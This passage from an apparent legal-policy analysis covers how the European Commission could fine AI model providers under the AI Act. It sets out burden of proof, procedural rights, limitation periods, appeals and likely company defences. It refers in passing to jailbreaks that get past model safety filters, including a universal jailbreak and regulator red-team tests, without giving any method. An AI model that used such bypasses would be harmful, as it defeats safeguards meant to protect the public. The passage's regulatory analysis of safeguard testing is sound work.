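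On both routes the burden of proof is on the Commission, because it may fine a company only when it "finds" one of the four failures. For an alleged breach of Article 55, a company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, would have to explain why its safeguards are good enough before the Commission had to show that they aren't. If the company offered little evidence, the Commission could count that against it, but would still have to establish the infringement before imposing a fine.

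A signatory can first cite the Code in its defence. The Commission then has to show that the company didn't follow the Code, or that following it wasn't enough in the particular case. Showing that it wasn't enough would be hard, given how much the Commission has encouraged companies to rely on the Code.

A case over a misleading answer depends on whether the answer was about a fact, and it makes little difference whether the company signed the Code. "Our filter is robust" is close to an opinion, and a company could defend it for years. But "We know of no way past the filter in Maltese" is false if an engineer reported one the month before. The company might reply that the people who wrote the answer hadn't heard about the report, but it looks negligent if it didn't ask its own engineers before answering a regulator.

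### From opening a case to a decision

The Commission can request information, evaluate a model and demand measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, so it may already have most of its evidence when a case formally begins.

Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. The company can ask for an extension. The response can't exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The implementing regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing, so a company has no clear right to demonstrate a safeguard such as a filter to officials.

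The company can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the company can normally see the whole file without redactions, but they may not pass on what they read. If one of them joins the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, the Commission must be told.

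This would help if the Commission used a competitor's test results to show that a filter was below standard. The accused company couldn't examine its rival's data, but its outside experts could check whether the comparison was fair. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from them, for instance if the harm from a leak would outweigh the document's value to the defence. A detailed record of how to get past a competitor's biology filter might well qualify. The right of access also excludes the internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel.

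If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. It can reopen them if, for example, the company supplied false information or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if it continues over time, from the day it ends. Each investigative step, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years. If a company gave a misleading answer on 1 March 2027, the Commission would have until March 2032. A request for information on 1 March 2030 would extend this to March 2035, and further requests could extend it to March 2037 at the latest. Any time spent in court extends these deadlines. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and that period can also restart.

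A provider can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it, so an appeal carries a small risk. Article 101 gives the Court this wide power only over fines. To challenge an order to restrict a model, a company would have to use the ordinary procedure, in which the judges can annul the Commission's decision but not replace it with their own.

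### What a provider could argue

A provider's obvious defence is that a word as vague as "appropriate" gives no fair warning of what could lead to a fine. This would be quite convincing if officials decided after a failure how strong the filter should have been, but much less so if they relied on the company's own figures. If a signatory's Model Report sets a limit of one successful jailbreak attempt in a hundred and testers succeed in five in a hundred, the Commission can base its case on that limit without defining "appropriate" for the whole industry.

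A company that names no such limit in its report is harder to fine. The Commission can respond by formally requesting numbers, or by arguing that a company without any threshold hasn't properly assessed the risk.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, offers a possible definition of adequate safeguards. It bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to recital 12, safeguards against this are adequate if they both align with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. The Commission could argue that a filter against biological weapons should meet at least the same test.

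A company would reply that lawmakers wrote this test for one ban and could have added it to Article 55. Part of the test might also help the company. Under the recital, providers should consider foreseeable ways around a safeguard "without significant technical modification", so the company could argue by analogy that it isn't responsible for an attacker who retrains the model. That argument would be weak for a signatory, because the Code explicitly requires signatories to test for fine-tuning attacks.

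Companies will also argue that no safeguard is perfect. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, an academic article, proposes criteria for matching safeguards to how severe and uncertain a risk is. Under this approach, some remaining risk can be lawful, which would help a company whose filter occasionally lets through school-level biology much more than one whose filter lets through a missing step in making a weapon. The Commission can accept that safeguards are imperfect and still argue that a determined attacker shouldn't get past them in ten minutes.

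A signatory's best defence is probably that it did everything the Code asked and still couldn't have known about the weakness. This addresses negligence, which the Commission must prove if it can't show intent. If several good teams attacked the filter for weeks and a new kind of jailbreak appeared a month later, a fine for the failure would be hard to justify. But after AISI's results, a company can't claim that nobody could have foreseen a universal jailbreak. It should have allowed for one in its safety margin and had a plan for responding. A company that learned of the jailbreak in June and did nothing until September also can't claim it didn't know.

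The provider could challenge the Office's test. The Office's experts may have had access to the weights, unlimited queries and accounts that nobody could ban, none of which an ordinary criminal has. This objection is reasonable if the Commission presents the result as a measure of the risk from ordinary customers. The Office can prepare for it by repeating the successful attack through a normal account and recording how much work it took. If the attack no longer works because the provider has fixed the filter, the earlier records become the main evidence. The fix may reduce the fine by shortening the infringement, but it doesn't change what customers could do before it.

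A company could also argue in its defence that it can't be fined for something it did and finished in the year before the Commission's enforcement powers began. That argument would probably cover an exaggerated report from early 2026 if the company had corrected it by the summer, but it wouldn't cover a weak filter that the company was still using in September, or a false figure that it repeated in answer to a formal request.

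### How long a case could take

The Commission has not yet fined anyone under Article 101, so the closest comparison is its case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened that case in December 2023, within months of the rules taking effect for the largest platforms. It sent X preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, just under two years after opening the case.

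The decision covered X's paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It did not settle the harder question of whether X had done enough against illegal content, which had been part of the case from the start. A case against a model provider could easily follow the same pattern, with an early fine for a misleading answer and a much longer dispute about whether the safeguards were good enough.

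At the same pace, a case opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine around the end of 2028. The company would probably have replaced the model several times by then. The AI Office could be slower, because the DSA team had more staff and years of experience with competition cases, according to Christoph. A simple case about one false answer might be quicker. Politics could also delay a decision. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under another law, the Digital Markets Act.

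By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no order or fine against a model provider under these powers. Hardwareluxx reported in October that the Commission had so far found no infringement in connection with the summer's incidents. In November, Virkkunen said that several US states were already investigating, according to ECO, but she announced no Commission proceedings. As with evaluations, the Commission could have opened a case without the public knowing.
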